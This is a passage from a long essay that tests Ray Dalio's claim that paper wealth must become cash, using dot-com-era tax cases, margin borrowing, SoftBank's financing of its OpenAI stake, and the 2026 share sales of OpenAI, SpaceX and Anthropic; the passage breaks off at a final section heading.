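She could have avoided this by selling before the end of the year, but then she would have paid ordinary income tax on the gain. Advisers often recommended keeping the shares for at least a year because that could qualify her for the lower rate on long-term gains.

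Ron Speltz took that advice. He worked for McLeodUSA, a telecommunications company in Iowa, on a salary of about $70,000. In 2000 he exercised options he had saved for eight years, partly to build a house, and kept the shares. His letter to the Senate, *Iowa Family Appeals to Senate Finance Committee for Assistance with ISO-AMT Nightmare* (Speltz, 2005), gives the result:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
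| The family's taxable income for 2000 | $105,461 |
| Federal AMT | $206,191 |
| Iowa tax | $46,792 |
| Federal and Iowa tax together | $252,983 |

The tax was 2.4 times the family's taxable income, and the shares had collapsed by the time they learned of it. They borrowed $134,000, according to Accounting Today's *Tax Court offers no help for AMT on ISO exercise*. They paid their Iowa tax in full and $94,484 of the federal tax, but still owed almost $112,000. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rejected their settlement offer, decided they could afford $2,366 a month and put a lien on their home.

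In December 2000, Robert Merlo paid $9,225 for shares in his employer, Exodus Communications, that were worth $1,075,289. He could not sell them then because the company had temporarily barred employees from trading, though they could still exercise options. Eleven months later, the company declared the shares worthless. In *Merlo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (King, 2007), an appeals court ruled that he still owed tax on their December 2000 value and could not use the later loss to reduce that tax.

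These cases support Dalio's point about taxes on paper gains and show that much of the wealth can be gone before the bill is due. But they don't show that such taxes cause a market to fall. Tax on options exercised in 2000 was due in April 2001, after the Nasdaq had lost about two-thirds of its value. Speltz also borrowed the money for his tax bill, because his shares were no longer worth enough to cover it.

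Another case comes closer to the process Dalio describes. Between March and July 2000, an Allegiance Telecom employee named Racine exercised options on shares worth $1.97 million. Her gain was immediately subject to ordinary income tax, and the company asked her for about $625,000 to cover it. According to PLANSPONSOR, she borrowed about $684,000 against the shares to pay for the tax and the options. The loan exposed her to forced selling, and her broker issued margin calls as the share price fell.

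There is no reliable count of employees in a similar position. A San Francisco financial planner told CNNMoney that it was "very common" to see people who owed AMT on shares now worth less than they had paid for them, but she had many clients at technology companies.

Congress took years to help. People who paid the AMT received a credit against their future ordinary tax, but many had far more credit than they could use. A law signed at the end of 2006 let them claim it faster, generally up to the greater of $5,000 or 20% of the old unused amount each year. In August 2008 the IRS agreed to stop collecting the debts while Congress worked on a fuller solution. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, passed that October mainly to rescue the banks, raised the yearly limit to 50%, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The act also cancelled any option-related AMT still owed on 3 October 2008,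 according to the IRS's *Credit for Prior Year Minimum Tax*.

### The tax deadline of April 2000

Taxes on the gains of 1999 are a more likely cause of forced sales in the crash itself. The Nasdaq fell 25% in the week that ended on Friday 14 April 2000, and income tax was due the following Monday. Curatola, Cataldo and Savage (2000) pointed out in *Tax Payments and the Stock Market 'Crash'* that many people had to pay both the rest of their 1999 tax and the first instalment for 2000 that day.

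The economist Larry Kudlow argued in National Review (2000) that some high earners may not have expected such large tax bills. Employers typically withheld 28% of a bonus, but the top rate was about 40%, so someone with a $100,000 bonus could owe another $12,000 in April. Kudlow wrote that accountants he knew had seen a huge volume of selling to pay taxes, but he accepted that this would not explain Friday's fall.

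There is little evidence that taxes made the dot-com crash worse. Curatola and colleagues suspected they did, but when they asked by how much, they answered, "We don't know." They thought the main cause was unexpectedly high inflation, which made investors fear further interest rate rises.

If people had been selling heavily to pay tax, individual investors should have been net sellers. In the records that Griffin and colleagues examined, most groups of individuals were net buyers in both March and April. The exception was customers of full-service brokers, who are more likely to be rich, so some of them may have been selling to pay tax.

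The tax bills also look too small to explain the crash. Americans owed roughly $110 billion in capital gains tax for 1999, or about 0.6% of the value of the stock market. If they had raised all of it by selling shares in April, and each dollar of sales had cut the market's value by $5, the market would have fallen by about 3%. In practice, many had already paid in instalments or put money aside when they sold.

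Curatola and colleagues write that tax-related falls have usually reversed within about three days. The Nasdaq did jump 14% on the Monday and Tuesday after 14 April, but by late May it was below its 14 April level. Tax payments might have moved some of the decline into the week of 14 April, but they cannot explain a crash that had begun five weeks earlier and continued for another two and a half years.

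Taxes can affect when people sell, though. In *Capital Gains Holding Periods and Equity Trading*, Blouin, Raedy and Shackelford (2000) studied a 1998 law that let investors qualify for a lower tax rate sooner. Among the recently listed companies it affected, those whose shares had risen most had the heaviest trading and the worst returns on the day the change became public. Those investors were selling voluntarily to take advantage of a lower tax bill.

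### Lower hopes for profits

Many people at the time thought investors had simply lost faith in the companies' profits. The Washington Times (2000) described investors retreating first from online retailers, after a disappointing Christmas, and then from news and entertainment websites, as start-ups pushed back the dates when they expected to turn a profit. When the Nasdaq dropped on 12 April, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000) blamed an analyst who had cut his forecast of Microsoft's revenue.

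Reports like these are weak evidence, because newspapers give a reason whenever share prices fall. Griffin and colleagues found that institutions' trades and share prices moved together even on days without news about the company, so company news can't be the whole explanation.

The prices are better evidence. Ofek and Richardson had earlier calculated that internet companies' prices were justified only if their profits grew several times as fast as those of the fastest-growing 2% of companies had over the previous forty years. A small loss of confidence could therefore do great damage, as in 1929. The doubters turned out to be right, as the reported profits of S&P 500 companies fell by about half in 2001 and many internet companies never made a profit.

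None of this explains why the market turned in March 2000 rather than six months earlier or later. Rising interest rates, new shares and the cash survey may all have contributed to the timing. But investors' expectations, the explanation Dalio rejects, account for the size of the fall much better than any need for cash that researchers have measured.

### The recession of 2001

The recession that followed lasted from March to November 2001. American output shrank by less than 1%, compared with more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Unemployment peaked at 6.3% in 2003, while in the Depression it reached about 25%.

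One reason is that investors had borrowed much less. Margin debt peaked at about $279 billion in March 2000, or 1.6% of the value of the stock market, and fell by about $27 billion in April. If borrowers had repaid that $27 billion entirely by selling shares, a multiplier of 5 would have lowered the market by less than 1%. Willoughby reports that day traders who had used margin loans were hit hardest. But people who had invested their savings did not pass their losses on to lenders. Only 15 American banks failed in 2001 and 2002, compared with nearly 10,000 in the early 1930s.

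Telecommunications was the main exception. McLeodUSA and Exodus, where Speltz and Merlo worked, had borrowed heavily to build networks and data centres, and both went bankrupt. Many of their lenders were bondholders, who lost money but could not demand immediate repayment as bank depositors could in 1931.

Besides the difference in debt, the stock market as a whole fell much less than in the 1930s, depositors had insurance, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates eleven times in 2001. The financial crisis of 2008 is a closer comparison. American shares lost about half their value in both 2000–02 and 2007–09, and the Federal Reserve cut rates sharply both times. But in 2008 households had large mortgages on homes that were losing value, and banks had borrowed heavily to own those mortgages. Output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%.

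## Borrowing against AI shares instead of selling them

Racine, the Allegiance Telecom employee, got around Dalio's rule that "you can't spend the wealth" by borrowing against her shares to pay her tax bill. Owners can also spend more without selling by collecting dividends, or by saving less of their salaries because they feel richer.

Dividends matter least for AI stocks. The chipmaker Nvidia paid four cents a share in 2025 and ended the year at about $186 a share, so someone whose shares were worth $1 million at that price received roughly $215 in dividends.

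Saving less matters more than borrowing. A couple who earn $150,000 and usually save $20,000 might see their retirement account grow by $100,000 and decide to save only $17,000 that year. They spend an extra $3,000 without selling anything. Dalio could fairly answer that the $3,000 came out of their salaries, so they still paid with money, not wealth.

### How a loan secured on shares works

Borrowing is harder for Dalio to dismiss. Suppose a founder owns $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing, and she wants $10 million for a house. At the top federal tax rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, she would have to sell about $13.1 million of shares to keep $10 million.

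She could pledge shares to a bank instead. The bank lends a fraction of their value, perhaps half for a large listed company and much less if the price is volatile. To borrow $10 million at 50%, she needs to pledge at least $20 million of shares, and she would be wise to pledge more so that a small fall in the price doesn't trigger a margin call. She owes no tax on the $10 million because a loan isn't income. At 6% interest, the loan costs her $600,000 a year, which she can pay or, if the bank agrees, add to the debt.

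The tax saving is smaller than it first appears. Suppose she adds the interest to the debt, and her shares also grow by 6% a year. After ten years, the $13.1 million of shares she kept are worth $23.5 million, and she owes $17.9 million. If she sells them then, she pays $5.6 million in tax and has just enough left to repay the loan, so she is no better off than if she had sold at the start.

Her heirs do much better if she dies before selling, because American law treats them as if they had bought the shares at the price on the day she died. Nobody ever pays income tax on her gain. Her heirs can sell the shares, repay the bank and keep the $5.6 million, though a large estate may owe estate tax. Tax lawyers call this strategy "buy, borrow, die". Borrowing also pays off if the shares gain value faster than the debt grows, as most founders expect of their own companies.

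### How much the very rich borrow

Most rich Americans don't seem to borrow much. Law professors Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow studied the wealthiest 1% of households in *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing in the Taxation of the Rich*. From 2004 to 2022, these households' new borrowing each year equaled only 1% to 2% of their economic income, a measure that includes paper gains. Their ordinary income generally covered their spending, so Fox and Liscow think "buy, save, die" describes them better than "buy, borrow, die".

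Their data come from a Federal Reserve survey that leaves out the 400 richest Americans, who may behave differently. Using tax records for that group, Balkir, Saez and colleagues estimate in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (2025) that it pays 24% of its economic income in total taxes, compared with 30% for the whole population. One reason is that many billionaires own companies that pay little in dividends, so they have little taxable income unless they sell shares. They might therefore want to borrow instead, but these figures don't measure how much they borrow.

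If the rich borrow little, the objection to Dalio is right in principle but involves fairly small sums. Low borrowing would also weaken his account of a crash, because owners without debts don't get margin calls.

Elon Musk has pledged far more than most. Tesla's 2024 proxy statement, a document for its shareholders, shows that he had pledged about 238 million Tesla shares as collateral for personal loans, more than half of those he owned outright. But Tesla limits such loans to $3.5 billion or 25% of the value of the pledged shares, whichever is less. At the share price that spring, $3.5 billion was about 8% of their value. Even if he had borrowed that much, the shares would have had to fall by more than 80% before he owed half of what they were worth.

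Musk came close to borrowing much more in 2022. To help pay for Twitter, he arranged a $12.5 billion loan secured on $62.5 billion of Tesla shares, according to his April filings. He dropped the loan in May and sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares over the year instead. Tesla's share price fell 65% in 2022. If he had taken the loan, the debt would have risen from 20% to more than 50% of the collateral's value by December, and he would probably have had margin calls.

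His sales came to less than 3% of Tesla's value, so with a multiplier of about 1, they explain little of the fall. Some investors may also have sold because they saw the founder selling.

### What SoftBank sold and borrowed

SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company run by Masayoshi Son, has borrowed much more. It owns most of Arm, a British chip designer, and about 13% of OpenAI. It needed cash because it had promised to buy more OpenAI shares on fixed dates. By February 2026 it had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, and it then agreed to pay another $30 billion in three instalments, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

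| Payment to OpenAI | Amount | Where most of the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | A short-term loan |
| December 2025 | $22.5 billion | Share sales, margin loans and other debt |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | A bridge loan from five banks |
| July 2026 | $10 billion | The same bridge loan |
| October 2026 | $10 billion | A new bank loan and bonds |

SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to invest some of the proceeds in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). That sale and sales of shares in two telephone companies raised a total of $10.1 billion, according to IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026). SoftBank borrowed another $9.1 billion against its shares in Arm and its Japanese mobile business.

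Nobody has identified the buyers of the Nvidia shares, but they bought them without difficulty. The stake was little more than 0.1% of Nvidia, which at the end of that month became the first company worth $5 trillion. SoftBank also put the money into another AI company, unlike an owner who leaves the market to pay bills.

SoftBank was growing much wealthier on paper. Its *Financial Report 2026* (2026) shows $41.5 billion of investment gains at its Vision Funds in the year to March 2026, largely because OpenAI's valuation rose. But OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, and SoftBank still had to find cash for each instalment, much as Dalio would expect.

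According to the same accounts, SoftBank settled some of its older borrowing by handing over shares. It had raised cash years earlier through contracts on its shares in the Chinese company Alibaba, and when the last of these matured, it settled them with $8.6 billion of Alibaba shares. It settled loans secured on Deutsche Telekom shares the same way, with $4.3 billion of stock. In both cases, the borrowing amounted to a delayed sale. Banks in such deals usually protect themselves by selling borrowed shares at the start, so their selling probably affected the price long before SoftBank gave up its own shares.

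SoftBank's loan against Arm is bigger. It borrowed $8.5 billion in 2023 and later added $11.5 billion, with at least 769 million Arm shares as collateral. The lenders agreed to move the repayment date from September 2026 to September 2027, but if Arm's share price falls far enough, they can demand cash or early repayment before then.

The Arm loan is non-recourse, meaning the lenders can take the collateral but can't pursue the parent company, SoftBank, for any shortfall. That protects SoftBank more than other Arm shareholders. The pledged shares are about 70% of the company, while the public owns just over a tenth. To sell the pledged shares quickly, lenders would need buyers for several times as many shares as the public holds.

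### How lenders and shareholders reacted

In March 2026, five banks agreed to lend SoftBank up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group to Get 40 B. Dlrs for Investment in OpenAI* (2026). But the credit rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank that month because the company depended so heavily on OpenAI. By April, insuring SoftBank's debt against default cost about 3.6% a year, though its shares had risen about 31.5% since January (The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 billion loan backed by OpenAI shares* gives the share price and the rating change).

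SoftBank also tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The Next Web's *SoftBank wants to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake* put the interest rate at about 7.88% and the stake's notional value at around $110 billion. The talks had stalled by June, after SoftBank cut its request to $6 billion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *سوفت بنك" تفشل في اقتراض 6 مليارات دولار*. Lenders may have doubted the valuation, or wondered how they would sell so many unlisted shares if SoftBank didn't repay.

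By September, SoftBank could borrow easily again, though not cheaply. About 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, more than it had asked for, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), which also lists a $10 billion margin loan on the OpenAI stake among SoftBank's recent financing. SoftBank then decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion of the bridge loan six months early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). It had replaced most of the $40 billion debt with smaller debts due later.

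SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% on 14 September, just after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. A listing would have made it easier for SoftBank to sell some of its stake.

By October, the annual cost of insuring SoftBank's debt had reached 4.32%, or $432,000 for every $10 million, the highest in almost four years. *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (袁, 2026) reports that SoftBank was paying up to 9.75% on new bonds and that its shares had lost more than half their value since June. The analyst David Gibson compared SoftBank to a roulette player who used to bet on many numbers and now bets only on red or black.

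SoftBank reported a quarterly loss of about $7 billion on 10 November. More than half of it came from $3.7 billion of charges on power equipment for data centres, according to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). SoftBank's shares had jumped nearly 14% that day before the results came out, according to Kageyama's *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (2026). The shares fell as much as 11% the next morning, and by nearly 15% on 25 November.

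### When a borrower can keep refinancing

Dalio replies to the borrowing objection that a loan only postpones the need for money and sets a date for it. In the World Economic Forum video, he said that investors in great new technologies "over-invest in them, and they create debt", as Pringle reported. SoftBank's Alibaba contracts fit his argument well. But a due date is harmless if another lender will replace the loan, and some borrowers can refinance for the rest of their lives.

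Whether investors can keep borrowing against their shares instead of selling them depends largely on how fast the debt grows compared with the value of the shares. Suppose an investor owes 30% of the value of her shares, the loan's 7% annual interest is added to the debt, and her lender allows the debt to reach 60% of the shares' value. If her shares also grow by 7% a year, she never reaches the limit. If they grow by 3%, she reaches it in about 18 years, and if they don't grow at all, in about ten. A 50% crash would put her at the limit immediately, even if the loan isn't due for years.

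Dalio expects poor returns over the next decade, which would make many loans that now seem safe risky, even without a crash. An owner who pays the interest out of her salary or dividends can keep her loan much longer, because her debt doesn't grow. The founder with a $10 million loan and $100 million of shares is probably safe too. Her shares would have to fall 80% before she owed half of what they were worth.

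SoftBank has less room. Its net debt was 13% of the value of its holdings at the end of June, and its policy is to stay below 25%. If its debt stayed the same, its holdings could lose about 48% of their value before it reached that limit. But SoftBank subtracts the Arm loan from the value of its Arm shares instead of counting it as debt, so a smaller fall in the shares themselves would bring it to the limit. The value of its OpenAI stake is also uncertain. According to 袁, hesitant investors had led OpenAI to cut the target valuation for its next fundraising from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

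SoftBank also can't count on income to cover its payments. Bloomberg expected the company to pay out at least $6 billion more cash than it received in the year to March 2027. SoftBank's policy of holding enough cash to repay two years of maturing bonds gives it time, but a large fall in Arm's share price could force it to use some of that cash early.

Dalio's reply therefore applies best to borrowers like SoftBank, who need new loans to cover old ones and whose collateral is the same few shares that worry their lenders. In 2026 those lenders charged more and sometimes refused to lend, but SoftBank still raised the money. It has not yet had to refinance after AI stocks have stayed low for a year or two, which would be much harder.

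### How much people spend when share prices rise

Most households never borrow against their shares, but they still spend a little more when the market rises. The results of *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021), are the usual benchmark, and imply that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The paper compared American counties whose residents owned many shares with counties whose residents owned few. When the market rose, employment and pay grew faster in the counties with more share wealth at businesses that depended on local customers, such as shops and restaurants, but not at factories that sold their goods elsewhere. This makes it more likely that local spending was the cause.

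More recent estimates vary widely. In October 2025, economists at JPMorgan calculated that 30 AI-related stocks had added about $5 trillion to household wealth in a year and about $180 billion to annual spending, or 3.6 cents per dollar of added wealth. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, put the general figure at about 5 cents that year, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. RSM's estimate is 1.2 to 1.7 cents. These three estimates come from forecasters' models. The county study uses older data but is better evidence of cause and effect.

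Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares, so if share prices fell 20%, Americans would bear about $11.5 trillion of the $14 trillion loss, some of it through pension funds. The table compares the resulting drop in spending with total consumer spending of about $22 trillion a year.

| Estimate | Spending per $1 of share wealth | Lost spending per year | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
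| RSM | 1.2 to 1.7 cents | $140 billion to $200 billion | 0.6% to 0.9% |
| Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek | 3.2 cents | $370 billion | 1.7% |
| JPMorgan | 3.6 cents | $410 billion | 1.9% |
| Oxford Economics | 5 cents | $575 billion | 2.6% |

Consumer spending normally grows by 2% to 3% a year after inflation, so the middle estimates would cancel most of a year's growth. The effect would probably build up over a year or two. It could be larger if people lost their jobs and cut their spending, or smaller if the Federal Reserve lowered interest rates.

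Rich households would take most of the losses. The Federal Reserve's survey found that 58% of American families owned some shares in 2022, usually through retirement accounts. But the Fed's wealth data show that the richest tenth of households hold close to 90% of all household-owned shares and mutual funds.

This concentration probably limits the damage to spending, since a billionaire who loses half his fortune can live as before. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (2020) that Swedes in the poorer half of the wealth distribution spent about 23% of a paper gain, while those in the top 30% spent about 3%. Both groups spent a larger share of their dividends than of their paper gains, which suggests that people treat money differently from wealth.

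Dalio is right that a market crash can hurt the wider economy, but much of the harm can happen without a scramble for cash. The couple with the retirement account might go back to saving $20,000 a year after a crash, even if they have no debts and never sell a share. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors estimate that a 20% change in share prices changes the total hours Americans work by at least 0.7% within two years if the central bank does nothing to offset it.

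## How SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI turn valuations into cash

To show how wealth differs from money, Dalio often uses the example of a private company that raises $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its founder becomes a billionaire, although the investors paid only $50 million. Lenders were slow to accept SoftBank's OpenAI shares as collateral, perhaps because OpenAI has a valuation but no stock market price.

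### How $50 million makes a billionaire

Suppose a founder owns all 100 million shares in her company. Investors pay the company $50 million for 5 million new shares, or $10 each. They now own 4.8% of the company and she owns 95.2%. At $10 a share, her stake is worth $1 billion.

She hasn't received any money herself. The $50 million is in the company's bank account, so she can spend it on engineers and computers but not on a house. To buy a house, she would have to find a buyer for some of her own shares, and investors who wanted 5% of the company may not want 10%. The company is valued at $20 for every dollar they invested because the valuation includes the shares they didn't buy.

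Few real founders still own their whole company when it reaches a $1 billion valuation, so they are usually worth a few hundred million dollars at that point. Much bigger deals work the same way. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new money. The new investors got 6.7% of the company, and the deal valued everyone else's shares at $900 billion.

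### Why a private valuation can be too high

A private company's headline valuation is calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones. But the newest investors often get preferred shares, which have rights that the founder's and employees' ordinary shares lack.

Suppose the investors in the example have the right to take back their $50 million before anyone else gets paid. If another company later buys the business for $100 million, the investors get their $10 a share back, but the founder gets only 50 cents a share and loses 95% of her paper wealth. The investors were willing to pay $10 partly because of that protection, so $10 was too high a price for her shares, which lacked it.

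The economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated the size of this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the legal filings of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion to work out what each class of share was worth. The reported valuations were 48% too high on average, and the ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. Nearly half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

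The payments company Square is one example. In 2014 investors paid $15.46 a share, which implied a valuation of $6 billion, but Square promised them extra shares if it later listed at too low a price. A year later, it listed at $9 a share. The investors got their extra shares, but employees with ordinary shares got no compensation.

These figures come from a model and from companies that raised money before the AI boom, so they can't show how accurate OpenAI's valuation is. Large investors have also bought ordinary shares from OpenAI's staff at the full headline price, which suggests they didn't think special rights were worth much in OpenAI's case.

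### How OpenAI's staff sell their shares

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on an exchange, and they often need the company's permission to sell at all. OpenAI has let employees sell through tender offers, in which outside investors buy shares from existing holders. The company agrees a price with the investors, limits how much each person may sell, and gives staff a few weeks to decide.

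In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, Bloomberg and CNBC reported. The buyers included SoftBank, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and the fund manager T. Rowe Price. None of the money went to OpenAI. The sellers turned 1.3% of the company into cash, though OpenAI had allowed them to sell up to $10.3 billion of shares.

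A tender offer is nearly the opposite of forced selling, because the buyers commit their money before anyone sells and employees who dislike the price can refuse. But it works only when outsiders want the shares. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that OpenAI was last valued at $852 billion, and that demand for its shares had reportedly fallen among investors who trade private stock. A valuation from a funding round stays the same until the next deal, even if nobody would still pay that price.

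Listing on an exchange would give OpenAI's shareholders a daily price and many more potential buyers. OpenAI has filed for a listing, but by August the date had slipped from late 2026 towards 2027 amid "shifting market dynamics", according to Lichtenberg. Altman confirmed the delay in September. It keeps many new shares off the market for now, but OpenAI has to rely on private investors for longer, and its shareholders have to wait to sell on an exchange.

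### SpaceX's listing

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Its share sale, a record at the time, raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total after the banks running it used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

The money from SpaceX's IPO seems to have gone to the company and not to its existing shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* describes sales by existing shareholders as a break with SpaceX's approach. SpaceX will probably need the money, since the rating agency S&P expects it to spend more cash than it brings in until at least 2029.

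SpaceX shares went on sale at $135 in June, rose above $225 and fell back below $135 by early August (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*). Someone who bought near the top lost at least 40% in less than two months.

Most insiders could not have caused that fall by selling, because the price had already dropped below $135 before a large release of their shares on 6 August. Their lock-ups were due to expire in stages, and the August release was large enough to more than quadruple the number of shares investors could trade. At the offer price, $85.7 billion is about 635 million shares, so the release must have covered at least another 1.9 billion, worth more than $250 billion.

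Investors may have sold early because they expected insiders to be allowed to sell soon. The Irish Times' *SpaceX shares will face test as insider lock-ups unwind* (2026) warned about this in June. But the shares would have fallen just as far if investors had decided that $225 was too much. Schultz had the same problem separating the two explanations for internet stocks in 2000, which fell just as far when their insiders still couldn't sell.

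### Who got the money when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. The sale beat SpaceX's record. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

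The table separates the money that companies raised from the money that their shareholders received.

| Sale | To the company | To selling shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tender offer, October 2025 | none | $6.6 billion |
| Anthropic funding round, May 2026 | $65 billion | none reported |
| SpaceX listing, June 2026 | $85.7 billion | apparently none |
| Anthropic listing, November 2026 | $91.6 billion | $2 billion |
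| Anthropic's sale to technology companies, November 2026 | $26 billion | none |

Shareholders received only about 3% of the total. Most of the cash went to the companies, and most of the wealth stayed on paper. These sales are therefore poor examples of the situation Dalio describes, in which owners have to turn their wealth into money.

Anthropic's staff had other chances to sell, though. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the company was planning a tender offer at a valuation of about $350 billion. Anyone who sold at that valuation received less than a third of what the same shares sold for in November.

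Staff could also sell on the exchange from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the prospectus, the legal document for buyers, which said that employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares that day. At the closing price, those shares were worth nearly $31 billion, about fifteen times as much as existing shareholders sold in the offering. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them this group sold.

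Some of them may have owed tax. Many private companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which typically become shares when the company lists and are then taxed as salary. An employee in California who receives $1 million of shares can owe more than $400,000 in tax. Companies usually keep some of the shares and pay the tax themselves, or let staff sell enough to cover it. The tax must be paid in cash by a deadline, as with the debts in Dalio's account, but the need for cash comes from the listing rather than a falling market.

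### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The 34% rise that many reports gave for the day was the gain at the opening trade.

| Date | Price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion |
| 19 November, opening trade | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion |
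| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.10 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.42 trillion |
| 4 December, morning | $114.44 | $1.53 trillion |

These market values count only the 13.4 billion shares that exist. Most headlines valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price because they also counted shares that staff and others may receive later. The higher figure is useful for judging the price of a share of the company's future profits, but it includes nearly $400 billion of shares that nobody owns yet.

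Anthropic's share price fell below its IPO price of $83 on the fourth day of trading, during a wider fall in technology stocks. It reached a low of $75.61 that day (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Between the first trade and that day's close, Anthropic's shareholders lost nearly $400 billion on paper. That is more than three times what investors had paid for all the shares sold in the listing, so most of the lost wealth had never been cash.

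Then the price recovered. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported a gain of 15.9% on 30 November. TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reported that the shares briefly reached $124.17 on the morning of 4 December before dropping to $114.44.

Index funds probably helped. They have to own the shares in the index they track, so when the index provider MSCI added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, funds that track its indexes had to buy the shares at about that time, whatever the price. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Anthropic joins another widely followed index, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December.

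But 30% of the offering is only 2.5% of the company. With a price multiplier of about 1, which is typical for a single company, those purchases would raise the price by 2.5%. The effect may be larger while most shareholders still can't sell, but it seems unlikely to explain a 40% rise in eight trading days. Traders knew about the MSCI purchases in advance, and the shares kept rising after the purchases ended.

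### The shares still to come

The 1.127 billion shares in the offering were 8.4% of the company. By MarketWatch's count, lock-ups on another 1.3 billion shares expire in four steps between 15 December and 2 February. A further 1.7 billion shares become free to trade after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, and more do so after each set of quarterly results, until the last lock-ups expire about a year after the listing.

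In the dot-com boom, nearly all of a company's insiders could usually start selling on the same day, six months after listing. Anthropic's schedule starts earlier and lasts longer, so no single date should be as dangerous, but investors will face the prospect of new shares coming onto the market for a year.

The shares released by 2 February, including the 315 million from the first day, make up about 12% of the company. With a multiplier of 1, selling all of them would lower the price by about 12%. Shareholders are unlikely to sell nearly that much, because some of the shares belong to Anthropic's business partners, and staff who turned down earlier chances to sell may well turn down this one too.

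Others may be keen to sell after seeing what happened at Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that listed about six months before Anthropic. Its shares later fell sharply, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

### Why Dalio worries about new shares

Dalio remarks that almost nothing is easier to produce than stock. When share prices double, a company can create new shares within weeks at almost no cost, whereas builders need years to put up more houses after house prices double. High share prices therefore attract new supply, and buyers have to keep finding more money to hold prices where they are.

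Companies also know more about their own business than the public does. A well-run company sells shares when it thinks investors are paying too much and buys them back when it thinks they're cheap. A surge in new shares may therefore be a sign that prices are too high, even if it isn't large enough to push them down. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found in 2000 that American companies tended to raise more of their money from shares, and less from debt, just before years of poor stock market returns.

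A weakness in Baker and Wurgler's evidence is that companies issue more shares after prices have gone up, so a crash will usually follow heavy issuance even if nobody at those companies saw it coming. Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston argued in 2005 that this explains the result, and that managers had no special ability to predict the market.

In his interview with Bartlett, Dalio described the kind of manager Baker and Wurgler had in mind, the head of an AI company who expected a downturn to make money harder to get. He sold shares while investors still wanted them, so his company now has less reason to sell more at a low price in a crash. Many internet companies in 2000 failed because they had waited too long to raise money.

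### Lamont's four signs of a bubble

Owen Lamont, a fund manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for four signs of a bubble, which Lichtenberg lists:

- Prices are extremely high.
- Many investors admit that prices are too high but expect them to keep rising.
- Companies issue a lot of new shares.
- A flood of new people enters the market.

Late in 2025, Lamont thought American shares were not yet in a bubble because the third sign was missing. Companies were buying back far more stock than they were issuing, which suggested that the people who ran them did not think their shares were absurdly expensive.

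Since then, two companies have set records for new listings within six months. Lichtenberg, writing between the two listings, called the third sign "no longer theoretical". The other three signs were easier to find even before that. Shares are expensive by most measures, and Dalio complains about inexperienced people betting with borrowed money. His advice not to sell just because there's a bubble comes close to the second sign, although he expects poor returns over ten years.

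### Whether the new supply is large

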